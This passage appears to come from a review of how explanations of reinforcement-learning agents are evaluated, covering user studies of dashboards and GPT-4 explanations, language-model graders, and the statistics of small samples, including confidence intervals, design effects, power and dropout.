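In the Space Invaders experiment, two such metrics would have ranked the explanations differently. Nearest neighbours were real frames, so they would score 100% on plausibility. The altered screenshots contained blurry patches and occasionally lost a bullet. In a separate test, 30 people rated their realism at 4.0 out of 6, against 5.0 for real frames. Plausibility would therefore have given the higher score to the nearest neighbours, which helped people least. Similarity would have given the higher score to the altered screenshots, because they stayed close to the original moment while the real frames often had aliens added or missing. Olson and colleagues couldn't have known which metric to trust without testing people.

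Metrics of the policy itself also can't help compare ways of presenting it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) proposes measuring how easily people could follow a policy by how much time and memory a computer needs to run it. This could help a developer choose between a small tree and a huge one, but not between showing the tree as a diagram and showing it as text, because the policy is the same either way. That choice made a clear difference to people in the simulated highway study.

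Gajcin and colleagues say themselves that their metrics don't measure usefulness to users, and they propose user studies as the next step. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, suggest a test that comes closer to usefulness while still involving no people. They would give a language model a broken agent and an explanation method, let it repair the agent, and score the result:

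$$\text{repair score} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

*P* is the agent's performance. If a healthy boiler controller earns −20 a day, a broken one −80 and the repaired one −35, the repair recovers 45 of the 60 points lost, for a score of 0.75. The explanation's contribution is this score minus the score the same language model achieves without the explanation. If the model scores 0.60 without it, the explanation contributes 0.15.

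Rachum and colleagues have published the design of the benchmark but no results. The planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high and a badly balanced reward function. Reward decomposition is among the first explanation methods they want to test. They expect at least one method to make repairs worse in some cases by pointing to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They would use the benchmark as a filter before human studies, since language models don't read structured text the way people read charts.

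### What the tasks demand

Participants could answer most of the XRL-DINE questions by finding the right part of the dashboard and interpreting it. Prediction tasks can also require little more than reading the explanation. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people see a Ms. Pac-Man screen with a decision tree and only need to follow the branches to work out which action the tree selects. On the simulated highway, participants also had to judge the traffic from a video and predict several actions in a row, so following one wrong branch could make the whole answer wrong.

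Identifying a goal usually takes knowledge of what different rewards would look like over time, but participants can sometimes manage without it. When shown the forecast of upcoming rewards, people in the Ms. Pac-Man study recognised the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time, but were close to chance on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign.

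Viewers choosing the better of two Pac-Man agents had to generalise from five scenes to a whole game and know what good play looks like. Finding the agent with the invisible ship was harder in a different way, because no single screenshot proves that an agent ignores its ship. Participants had to collect evidence over ten screenshots and keep the two agents apart, and many said that the tally of their own ticks had helped. Without it, they might have scored much lower with the same explanations.

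Engineers also have to remember what they learn. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study that tested 39 people on a robot's policy straight after a lesson, and 30 of them again one to one and a half days later. The study also scored answers by regret, which is how much worse an answer is than the best possible one, because marking answers right or wrong hides near misses. An engineer who expects the web-server agent to add one server when it adds two understands it better than one who expects it to remove three, but the correct-answer rate counts both answers as wrong.

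Repairing an agent is the most demanding test, because someone who finds the fault must still know how to fix it. A poor programmer could therefore make a good explanation look bad. To avoid this, Rachum and colleagues plan to check their benchmark against human readers by asking roughly 12 people with software experience objective questions, rather than having them repair agents.

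## Language-model explanations tested on readers

The Chat4XAI abstract mentions no test on readers, so evidence about readers has to come from similar systems. The closest is a method that Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested on 50 people in *Understanding Your Agent* (2023). They gave it a harder test two years later.

### Turning a decision path into a prompt

The agents work in a simulated search-and-rescue mission on a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The pair behaves in one of three ways. "Explore" agents visit every room before going back to deal with rubble and victims, "exploit" agents deal with them as soon as they find them, and "fixed" agents ignore both and walk a set route.

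The method needs only a record of what the agents saw and did, so it would also work for agents without action values, which XRL-DINE can't explain. The software first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. To explain a move, it follows the tree's branches for the current situation and writes each test as a line of text, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". GPT-4 receives these lines, called the decision path, with the agent's move, a description of the game, a note on what the lines mean and three worked examples. The prompt also warns that the agent may not be acting sensibly. In one of the examples, 32 lines about rooms become a short explanation that the engineer is moving east to reach some rubble.

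The tree only imitates the agent, and it chose the same action between 83% and 100% of the time, depending on the role and behaviour. When the two disagree, the software gives no explanation. This avoids some errors but leaves up to a sixth of an agent's moves unexplained, possibly including the odd moves that a developer most wants to understand. Even when the actions match, the tree may have chosen the move for a different reason.

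### Scoring the text by hand

The researchers checked by hand whether each explanation correctly identified the agent's strategy, the type of target it was heading for and the exact target. An explanation that gives the wrong pile of rubble as the engineer's target is right on the second point but not the third. The researchers knew the correct answers because the agents followed hand-written rules (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*). This makes the answer key reliable, but these agents hadn't learned their behaviour from rewards.

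For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations from a sample of the agent's past moves and from the current situation alone. The table shows how often GPT-4 identified the strategy. In the first two rows, the agent's current move fits both exploring and exploiting.

| Agent's behaviour | Decision path | Sample of past moves | Current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 90% | 60% | 70% |
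| Explore | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed that any rescue agent would rescue people as soon as it could. It scored well on exploiting agents more because this assumption happened to fit them than because it understood them. A chatbot tested only on agents that behave as expected could look accurate for the same reason.

The path sometimes did worse than the alternatives when agents were about to reach their goal, although Zhang and colleagues write that it did worse only for exploiting agents with distant goals. For exploring agents about to reach their goal, explanations from the path named the exact target 70% of the time, against 95% with past moves and 90% with neither. The path contains only the tests behind the current move. When an exploiting agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 predicted the following move correctly 40% of the time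 with the path and 75% with past moves.

### What readers preferred

In the first study with readers, 40 people answered 1,106 questions. Each question showed a move, the situation before and after it, and two explanations. Participants chose the more helpful explanation or called it a tie. One explanation always came from GPT-4 given the decision path. The other came from GPT-4 given past moves, from a human expert who knew the agent's behaviour, or from a template that listed the path's tests.

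Participants preferred the path-based explanations to the template and to those based on past moves. They did not prefer the human expert's explanations. Participants did not have to answer any questions about the agent, so these results reflect their opinions.

About half of the explanations based on past moves contained a false statement or faulty reasoning, but these errors made no significant difference to how often people chose an explanation. Readers either missed the errors or didn't mind them, even though they could check the explanations to some extent by seeing what happened next.

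This is a serious problem with using preference as a measure. If readers' choices don't depend on whether the text is true, a preference test will show no improvement when a developer removes every false statement from a chatbot's answers, and her score may well go up if she instead makes the false answers read more smoothly. The preference for GPT-4's text over the template's also suggests that readers were responding to readability. The template's lines came straight from the tree, so GPT-4 could make them easier to read but couldn't add new facts about the agent.

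A non-significant difference doesn't prove that errors have no effect, and some errors are harmless. For example, an explanation may be wrong about a distant room but still right about where the engineer is going.

In a second study, 10 people had five minutes to question GPT-4 about each explanation and then rated whether this had helped. They found the questioning helpful when the agent explored and unhelpful when it exploited. Like GPT-4, they had expected the agent to exploit, so they had more to ask when it didn't. The researchers did not score GPT-4's replies. Participants sometimes asked what would happen in a different situation, and a path covering only the current move gives GPT-4 little information for answering that.

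### When readers had to predict

In the 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues showed 29 university students an agent's recent moves and had them predict the next one. The students then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. In a separate task, they compared pairs of explanations for helpfulness. The table compares the path-based explanations with each alternative.

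| Alternative | Predictions | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with past moves | Path-based better (odds ratio 14.2) | No significant difference |
| Template | Path-based better (odds ratio 18.1) | Path-based preferred |
| Human expert | No significant difference | Human expert preferred |
| No explanation | Path-based better (odds ratio 4.0) | Not compared |

The odds of a correct prediction are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. If students without an explanation were right half the time, their odds would be 1. An odds ratio of 4.0 would then give students with path-based explanations odds of 4, or 80% correct. Students with explanations from past moves would have odds of 4.0 / 14.2 = 0.28, or 22% correct, and students with the template would be right 18% of the time.

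These percentages are rough, because the 50% is invented and the ratios come from regressions that adjust for other variables. But they imply that readers did worse with two of the explanation types than with no explanation. Unfortunately, none of the study's hypotheses covers that comparison, which matters more to a developer than which explanation worked best.

Students' preferences mostly did not reflect how well the explanations helped them predict. They predicted far better with path-based explanations than with those based on past moves, but rated the two about equally helpful. They preferred the human expert's explanations to GPT-4's, though the expert's helped them no more. In interviews, some said they noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of another agent.

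Readers' preferences differed between the two studies. In the 2023 study, readers preferred path-based explanations to those based on past moves and did not prefer the human expert's. Both results changed in the 2025 study, which used the same method in the same game.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people can't reliably detect false statements. The students' marks were not significantly related to the real errors (odds ratio 1.6, where 1 means no relation). But the reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.3 to 10, so the students could have been very bad or quite good at spotting errors. It is safer to conclude that nobody has shown that readers catch a chatbot's mistakes.

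### A dashboard against a conversation

The loan study by He and colleagues comes closest to testing a conversation against charts. Participants judged ten loan applicants from eleven facts about each, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. There were five groups of about 61 people. The control group saw only the advice. The other four groups could also explore explanations, each through one of four formats: a dashboard, a conversation with prepared questions, a version of that conversation that challenged the participant's reasons, or a chat with GPT-4.

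According to the abstract, conversation led to a better understanding of the AI, but the study's test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two conversations with prepared questions. Aishwarya (2023), in *Interactive Model Explanations for Greater Intelligibility*, a master's thesis from the same project, reports more plainly that there was no significant difference in understanding, trust or reliance. The thesis has 245 participants, the same number as the study's first four groups combined. The GPT-4 group was added later and the study's preregistration didn't cover it, so its results deserve a little more caution.

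Most of the understanding measures were self-ratings. For the objective one, participants named the three facts that had most influenced their own decision, and the researchers compared these with the facts that had most influenced the AI. The GPT-4 group scored significantly worse than the other three groups given explanations. However, this measures whether people reason like the AI, and they can understand its reasoning without sharing it. Someone who saw that the AI put too much weight on income, and therefore ignored income, would lose points. Random choices would score about 0.59 out of 1 under the usual formula for this measure, so a score that looks good may be little better than chance.

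The results on reliance are clearer:

| Group | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Switched from a wrong answer when the AI was right | Final accuracy | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 |
| Prepared questions | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 |
| Prepared questions with challenges | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 |
| GPT-4 | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 |

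Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out and final accuracy did not differ significantly. When the AI gave bad advice, people who talked to GPT-4 kept a correct answer significantly less often than dashboard users did. They also took nearly twice as long, so rushing does not explain their mistakes. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications, so each person's score in the first column is very coarse, but the gap between 57% and 11% is large.

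Since this AI was not an RL agent and participants only had to decide whether to take its advice, the percentages do not show how well an engineer would do with Chat4XAI.

People's reactions to a fluent answer probably do carry over, because the dashboard and the conversations drew on the same explanation methods. An engineer could make a similar mistake with the boiler controller with the mistyped penalty. A chatbot might tell her, correctly, that the controller left the heating off because the penalty for using gas was higher than the penalty for a cold house. If that sounds sensible, she may accept the decision and never ask why the penalty for a cold house was so low.

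### Tools and summaries that readers haven't been quizzed on

*TalkToAgent* explains an RL agent that runs the two pumps for a set of water tanks. In the first of the evaluation's three parts, the researchers wrote 90 questions and checked whether a language model chose the right explanation tool for each. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 97.5% of the time when the prompt included a few examples, and the smallest model did so 88.7% of the time. Plant operators' own questions would probably be vaguer.

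The second part concerned alternatives to the agent's behaviour. An operator can ask what would have happened if the agent had been "more conservative", and the system turns that phrase into a number, α:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(a_t^{\text{old}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\right)$$

Here *a* is a pump's voltage at time *t*, and "old" marks what the agent actually did. If the agent jumped from 2 to 4 volts and α is 0.3, the conservative version goes to 2.6 volts, then to 3.02, and so on. GPT-4.1 always picked a suitable α, but the researchers decided what counted as suitable. An operator who says "conservative" may instead mean keeping the tank levels well below the brim. Operators could also ask about a completely different controller, for which the system writes new code. For those requests, the researchers counted the attempts needed to get code that ran and matched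 the request.

For the third part, the researchers read some of the explanations themselves and judged them accurate and intuitive. But whether an explanation is intuitive depends on its readers, and the researchers didn't test the explanations on anyone else. They also prompted the model to keep its answers short because too much information may distract users. That is plausible, but they didn't test it either.

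*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes summaries of an agent's whole strategy. A language model turns the agent's recorded experience into text, summarises it in stages, and merges several candidate summaries into one. Users strongly preferred these summaries to explanations that show examples of the agent's behaviour, and the summaries closely matched analyses written by experts. The match with experts is better evidence than user preference because it provides some check on the content. The paper reports no correct-answer rate for readers, so it is unknown whether they could predict what the agent would do.

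Admoni warns that the more abstract and fluent a summary is, the harder it is to tell whether it reflects the agent's real behaviour. In the rescue game, a reader can check "room (2, 2) contains rubble" by looking at the room. "The engineer generally puts rescue first but is careful in unfamiliar areas" is much easier to read but harder to check, because almost any series of moves would fit it. Merging several candidates doesn't solve this, since they may all contain the same mistake.

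### Language models as graders

Some researchers have a language model grade the explanations instead of testing readers. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *From XAI to Stories* for 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the language model that wrote the explanation, the prompt style, and whether the prompt listed how strongly each input had affected the forecast.

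Two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, graded each explanation from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts, and helpfulness. The method, G-Eval, has the grader work through a set of evaluation steps and then uses the probability it gives to each possible mark:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i \times P(\text{mark} = i)$$

If a grader gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, the score is 4.4. Explanations that would all get a 4 if the grader had to choose a whole number can therefore get different scores.

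The choice of model to write the explanations mattered most. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66 on a five-point scale, GPT-4o's 4.29 and the small Llama 3 model's 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the two graders, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Averaging the two graders' scores halves this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias could explain the whole 0.37-point lead over GPT-4o only if DeepSeek-R1 overrated its own explanations by 0.74 points, which seems a lot. The lead is probably real, though perhaps smaller than 0.37.

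More worryingly, the list of influences made little difference. Explanations written without it scored 4.49 for accuracy, against 4.53 and 4.57 with the two methods of producing the list. For helpfulness they scored slightly higher, 4.38 against 4.30 and 4.31. Only relevance to experts improved significantly with the list, and the effect was small. Without the list, the language model still had the forecast and the inputs, such as recent consumption and the week of the year, and could guess that people use more electricity in winter. But it had no information about what had driven that particular forecast. A chatbot without XRL-DINE's data could similarly write a believable explanation of a web-server agent based on traffic and costs, and a grader like this might give it nearly full marks.

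Belouadah and colleagues compared the majority vote of three language-model graders with experts' scores for 198 explanations of a simulated spacecraft's moves. For logical soundness, scored from 0 to 2, the graders matched the experts' scores 76% of the time. Because the experts gave 148 explanations full marks, a grader that gave every explanation full marks would have matched them 75% of the time. Weighted kappa for these scores was 0.63. The 0.77 in the abstract probably includes flawed explanations that the researchers wrote and added later.

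The graders were weakest on partly correct explanations, recognising only 1 of 12. They often gave full marks to fluent texts that made a few correct points and were vague about the rest. They also marked some correct explanations as wrong because the wording differed from the prompt, such as "assists" instead of "increases". When the researchers removed the correct points and kept the vague ones, or changed the wording to match the prompt, the graders got 85% of these borderline cases right.

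Even a perfect grader would judge only the text of an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people make better decisions with the highest-scoring explanations. Researchers could find out whether the scores are useful by checking if they predict readers' correct answers. The 2025 rescue study provides a rough check. GPT-4o ranked path-based explanations above those based on past moves, and students predicted much better with the path-based ones. The students showed no significant preference for either type.

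## What small samples of people and questions can show

The engineers' 76% correct-answer rate comes from 54 people and eight questions. Different engineers or different questions would have produced a different rate. A sample of 54 is not unusually small for this field. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies with between 3 and 680 participants, and 81 of them had fewer than 100. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found that about half of the quantitative user studies in healthcare had 16 participants or fewer.

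### The uncertainty in one task

On task 4, 33 of the 54 participants (61%) chose the right answer. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this result, where the true rate is the share of all comparable engineers who would solve the task. If many research groups repeated the study and each calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that people often misread this as a 95% probability that one particular interval contains the true rate.

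The textbook formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a rate *p* among *n* people. It works badly for small samples. If everybody answers correctly, the interval has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty at all. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, these "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 observations. One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

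$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 33 correct answers from 54 people, the interval runs from 48% to 73%. The table shows how the interval widens for smaller groups with about the same correct-answer rate.

| People | Correct answers | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 33 | 61% | 48% to 73% |
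| 22 | 13 | 59% | 39% to 77% |
| 14 | 9 | 64% | 39% to 84% |
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 25% to 84% |

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people. Even 54 people are too few to show which task was hardest, because tasks 1, 4 and 5 had 35, 33 and 34 correct answers. The results do show that task 4 was harder than task 3, which 51 people solved and whose interval runs from 85% to 98%.

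### LangXRL and its 14 participants

*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) tested a system called LangXRL on 14 people, seven of them RL developers and seven end users of the developers' agents. LangXRL hides one object at a time from the agent and measures how much the agent's choice of action changes. It then fills in a template with the most influential object, the action and its result, to explain, for example, that a car braked because a pedestrian was moving to the right. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether it acts differently.

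All 14 participants used both LangXRL and an older method trained on explanations written by people, in simulated driving and in battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Wu and colleagues planted errors by overriding the agent's decision at ten time steps in each task. In the driving task, the seven developers found 61 of 70 planted errors (87.1%) with LangXRL, compared with 66.2% with the older method. All participants then took over one of the cars for ten drives. They reached their destination without a collision 90.3% of the time after using LangXRL and 68.4% after using the older method. In StarCraft II, their teams won 65.2% of games after using LangXRL and 51.5% after using the older method.

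The study tests fault-finding by real developers, which makes it more realistic than the XRL-DINE questionnaire, but its reported gains are inconsistent. The abstract gives performance gains of 25.1% for driving and 16.9% for StarCraft II, while the results show gains of 21.9 and 13.7 percentage points, or 32% and 27% in relative terms. The older method's 66.2% also doesn't correspond to a whole number of errors out of 70. Wu and colleagues report no significance tests or confidence intervals, and they don't mention varying the order of the two systems. If the older method always came first, some of the improvement could be due to practice.

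Because each developer used both systems, seven people could still have provided decent evidence. If the systems were equally good, each developer would be equally likely to do better with either one. The p-value would then be 0.016 if all seven did better with LangXRL and 0.125 if six did. Wu and colleagues report only the pooled percentages, so readers can't tell whether everyone improved or only two or three improved a lot.

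### Why 432 answers are not 432 observations

In the XRL-DINE study, 54 people answered eight questions each, and 327 of the 432 answers were correct. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from 72% to 80%. That interval is too narrow, because each person's answers probably all depend on how well they understood the dashboard.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

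$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times r$$

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between answers by the same person. The answers are independent when *r* = 0, but when *r* = 1, one answer from a person determines the other seven, so the 432 answers carry no more information than 54. If we assume *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1. The 432 answers then carry as much information as about 139 independent ones, and the interval widens to 69–83%.

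Metzger and colleagues don't report the correlation between a person's answers, but their results limit its range. Eighteen people solved all eight tasks and one solved none, so the other 35 shared 183 correct answers. If each of those 35 got five or six right, the variance of the scores would be 1.85 times what independent answers would produce, which implies a correlation of about 0.12. If nearly all of them got either one or seven right, the correlation would be about 0.61. The 432 answers are therefore worth somewhere between 82 and 234 independent ones. Metzger and colleagues put the study's data in an online repository, so a reader could calculate the exact figure.

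The same correction applies to LangXRL's planted errors, since each developer looked for ten. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same developer, the 70 chances to find an error count as about 19 independent ones, and the interval around 87% runs from 66% to 96%.

### Eight questions are a sample too

These intervals describe how other engineers might do on the same eight questions. But those questions matter only as a sample of all the questions an engineer might have about an agent.

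The correct-answer rates for the eight tasks have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 13/√8, or 4.6 points. With only eight values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96. The same people's average on other questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 87%, a wider range than the 69% to 83% from sampling people. Even this range is optimistic, because it assumes the questions were drawn at random, but Metzger and colleagues wrote them to cover different uses of the dashboard.

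A chatbot's score depends even more on the choice of questions, because there is only one chatbot. If it answers all eight correctly, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval starts at the rate *p* for which eight correct answers in a row have a probability of 2.5%. Solving *p*⁸ = 0.025 gives 0.63, so the interval for similar questions runs from 63% to 100%, which includes the engineers' 76%. A chatbot that was right 76% of the time in the long run would get all eight questions right about one time in nine. The lower end of the interval would rise above 76% if the chatbot answered 14 out of 14 correctly, but not with a shorter perfect run.

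The chatbot did beat the engineers' average on these eight questions. The uncertainty is about whether it would do so on others.

Asking the same questions again tests the chatbot's stability but doesn't make up for having few questions. If a researcher asks each of eight questions 50 times and the chatbot always fails the same one, it gets 350 of 400 answers right, and the textbook formula gives an interval of 84% to 91%. But the design effect with *m* = 50 and *r* = 1 is 50, so the 400 answers are worth only eight independent ones. The exact interval for seven out of eight runs from 47% to nearly 100%. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites work in which allowing for repeated questions more than tripled the standard error.

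*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers report the uncertainty of any human baseline and how the human test differed from the AI's. A comparison of a chatbot's score with the engineers' 76% should include both.

### Six people from industry

XRL-DINE scores didn't differ significantly by job, but only six of the 54 participants worked in industry, while 44 were students or researchers. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, which fits the published results, the standard error of the difference between these groups is

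$$25 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{44}} \approx 10.9 \text{ points}$$

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 30 percentage points. For a difference that large, engineers from industry would have had to average about 46% against the others' 76%. They could easily have been 15 points worse than the others without the researchers detecting it. Metzger and colleagues accept that conclusions about specific types of engineers would need a larger study.

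Testing many subgroups makes a false positive more likely. Comparing every pair of four job categories takes six tests. If the job made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

### Who stopped, and who passed the checks

Of the 77 people who started the XRL-DINE questionnaire, 23 (30%) didn't finish. Leaving them out doesn't change the average if they would have done as well as the others. If those 23 had scored 50%, the average for all 77 would be 68%, and if they had only guessed, it would be 59%. Some may have left because they found the dashboard confusing. Others may have been interrupted, since the questionnaire was meant to take 30 to 45 minutes and didn't let people pause and return.

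*Comprehension vs. Adoption* (2026) tested how well people understood a programming tool. It lost 21% of its participants across several experiments and warns that those who finished may have been the most motivated. Dropout is more damaging in a controlled study if it differs between groups. People without a dashboard might give up on questions that seem unanswerable, leaving a control group of unusually determined or knowledgeable engineers, and the study would then underestimate the dashboard's benefit.

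Filtering by comprehension checks also changes who is in the sample. The 22 people who passed every check averaged 82%, about 11 points more than the other 32. With the same standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% interval for that difference is −3 to 24 points, so the checks may not have separated strong participants from weak ones.

In a controlled study, the filter could itself create a difference between the groups. Some of the checks asked which part of the dashboard shows what, which a control group without the dashboard can't answer. If only the dashboard group were filtered, its most careful readers would be compared with everyone in the control group. Researchers should use checks that both groups can answer, and give them before the groups see different material.

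*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a study of predictive policing, shows how to plan for exclusions. It needed about 179 people and recruited 209. Attention checks removed 14% of them, leaving 180. The XRL-DINE checks would have removed 59% of participants, which changes the population the result describes.

### When students can stand in for engineers

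Nearly half of the XRL-DINE participants were students, and whether that matters depends on the task. *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 computer science students with 42 professionals at three company offices in Italy. Both groups tried to fix bugs planted in a small Java version of Pac-Man, and students fixed 55% of theirs while professionals fixed 28%.

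This doesn't mean that students are better programmers. They had four bugs and 40 uninterrupted minutes, while professionals had six bugs, 45 minutes and three interruptions that imitated messages from a customer or manager. Students fixed 2.2 bugs on average and professionals 1.7. The students had also just had training in fixing bugs and several practice sessions. The professionals at one of the three offices, who had the least experience and the most master's degrees, did not differ significantly from the students. But only 11 people took part there, so this is weak evidence that the two groups were equally good.

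Romano and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which students and professionals performed similarly when a technology was new to both or when the students had enough training. These results support using students to test whether people can read XRL-DINE's charts, because the charts are new to almost everyone. They give less support for using students to test whether engineers would spot a bad trade-off in a system they have run for years.

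Even if students and engineers get similar scores, an explanation may help one group more than the other. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistance in code review, which may help beginners more than experts. If a dashboard raised students' scores by 25 points and experienced engineers' scores by 10, a study with 48 students and six experienced engineers would find an average benefit of about 23 points. In a workforce that is 80% experienced, the average benefit would be 13 points.

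Transportability methods correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it has too few of. This requires data on the workforce and at least some participants of every relevant kind. Frattini and colleagues therefore advise researchers who already have a sample of students to recruit a few senior engineers rather than many more students. But a few may not be enough for a precise answer. If six experienced engineers carried 80% of the weight, the result would be about as uncertain as one from nine equally weighted participants.

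### Power and unequal groups

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and calculate in advance how many participants they need. In explainable AI, they rarely report doing so. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 papers with user studies and found that 88% gave no reason for their sample size, yet 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general.

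How researchers divide participants into groups also affects statistical power. The table compares two possible splits of the 73 engineers in the 2024 XRL-DINE study, assuming a true benefit of 15 points and a standard deviation of 25 points in individual scores.

| Hypothetical split | Standard error of the difference | Power | Benefit detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 and 36 | 5.9 points | about 70% | 16 points |
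| 54 and 19 | 6.7 points | about 60% | 19 points |

The smaller group limits the precision of the comparison. A split of 54 and 19 gives about as much information as two groups of 28, which would take 17 fewer people.

Comparisons on single tasks have much less power. If 61% of people would solve a task with the dashboard and 41% without it, a study with groups of 37 and 36 has only about a 40% chance of a significant result, so a per-task analysis could miss most of the tasks on which XRL-DINE helps. It could also overstate the benefit on the rest, because the observed difference must be at least 23 points to be significant, while the true difference in this example is 20 points.

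### What the remedies cost

Large samples are easier to recruit when participants don't have to be software engineers, who charge more and are harder to find. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions and recruited 320 online. It paid them $6.10 each for an estimated 15 minutes, or just under $2,000 in total. But 71% of them reported less than moderate familiarity with AI.

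Adding questions is cheaper than recruiting more people, but it mainly reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the 54 engineers had answered 16 questions instead of eight, with a correlation of 0.3, their answers would have been worth 157 independent ones instead of 139. Doubling the number of engineers would have raised the figure to 279. But using 16 questions would cut the standard error due to the choice of questions from 4.6 points to about 3.3, and adding engineers would not reduce that error. The extra questions would take each person about ten more minutes and probably lead to more dropouts. Towers and colleagues, who asked four questions about each explanation format, would ask five or six next time, or show each person fewer formats and ask 10 to 12.

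A mixed-effects model handles both samples in one analysis. For a test of a dashboard against a control group, it could look like this:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,x + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{question}}$$

*P* is the probability of a correct answer, and *x* is 1 for people with the dashboard and 0 for the control group. The term *u* accounts for differences in ability between people, *v* accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, and *b* is the dashboard's effect after allowing for both. *Explanation Navigator* used a model with both kinds of variation. Estimating how much people and questions vary requires enough of each, and eight questions give a poor estimate. Bowyer and colleagues found that even error bars adjusted for clustering were unreliable in small datasets, and they favour Bayesian methods for such data.

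Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and analysis plan before collecting data. For XRL-DINE, it would have settled in advance whether the main result was the 76% for all participants or the 82% for those who passed the checks. Preregistration is inexpensive and somewhat limits researchers' freedom, but they can still explore other patterns if they label them as exploratory. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework for AI evaluations, has researchers report which analyses they planned in advance, how they chose the sample size and how they dealt with answers that depend on each other.

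Replication is the most expensive remedy because it requires another study, but it is the only one that can show whether the results hold for a different agent. A second study with 54 new engineers, eight new questions and another agent would be more informative than asking 54 more people the original questions.

### What a small study can establish

A small sample can be enough to show a large effect. Even if each person's eight answers were perfectly correlated, the interval for XRL-DINE's correct-answer rate would be about 64% to 87%, far above the 21% expected from guessing.

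The coffee-robot experiment by Singh and colleagues had only 70 participants. In the scenario where the researchers had moved an essential object, 32 of the 37 people given explanations found the cause of the failure, compared with 11 of the 33 who were not. The difference is 53 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 31 to 69. The true effect could be much smaller than 53 points, but even a 31-point improvement would be well worth having.

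Small studies are also good at finding faults in a tool's design. For example, 31% of users rated the XRL-DINE dashboard as hard to learn. If a problem affects that share of users, the chance that at least one of five testers runs into it is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. A pretest with five people, like the one Metzger and colleagues ran, is therefore an easy way to find common problems, but it would find a problem that affects one user in twenty only 23% of the time.

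*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested a tool for searching an agent's behaviour. Participants exceeded the chosen success threshold on every question, but some struggled with the syntax for describing constraints and relations between agents. In the LangXRL study, some participants didn't know how to use the editing feature effectively, so Wu and colleagues proposed a simpler first screen with further options underneath. Developers can act on such a problem without knowing whether it affects 20% or 60% of users.
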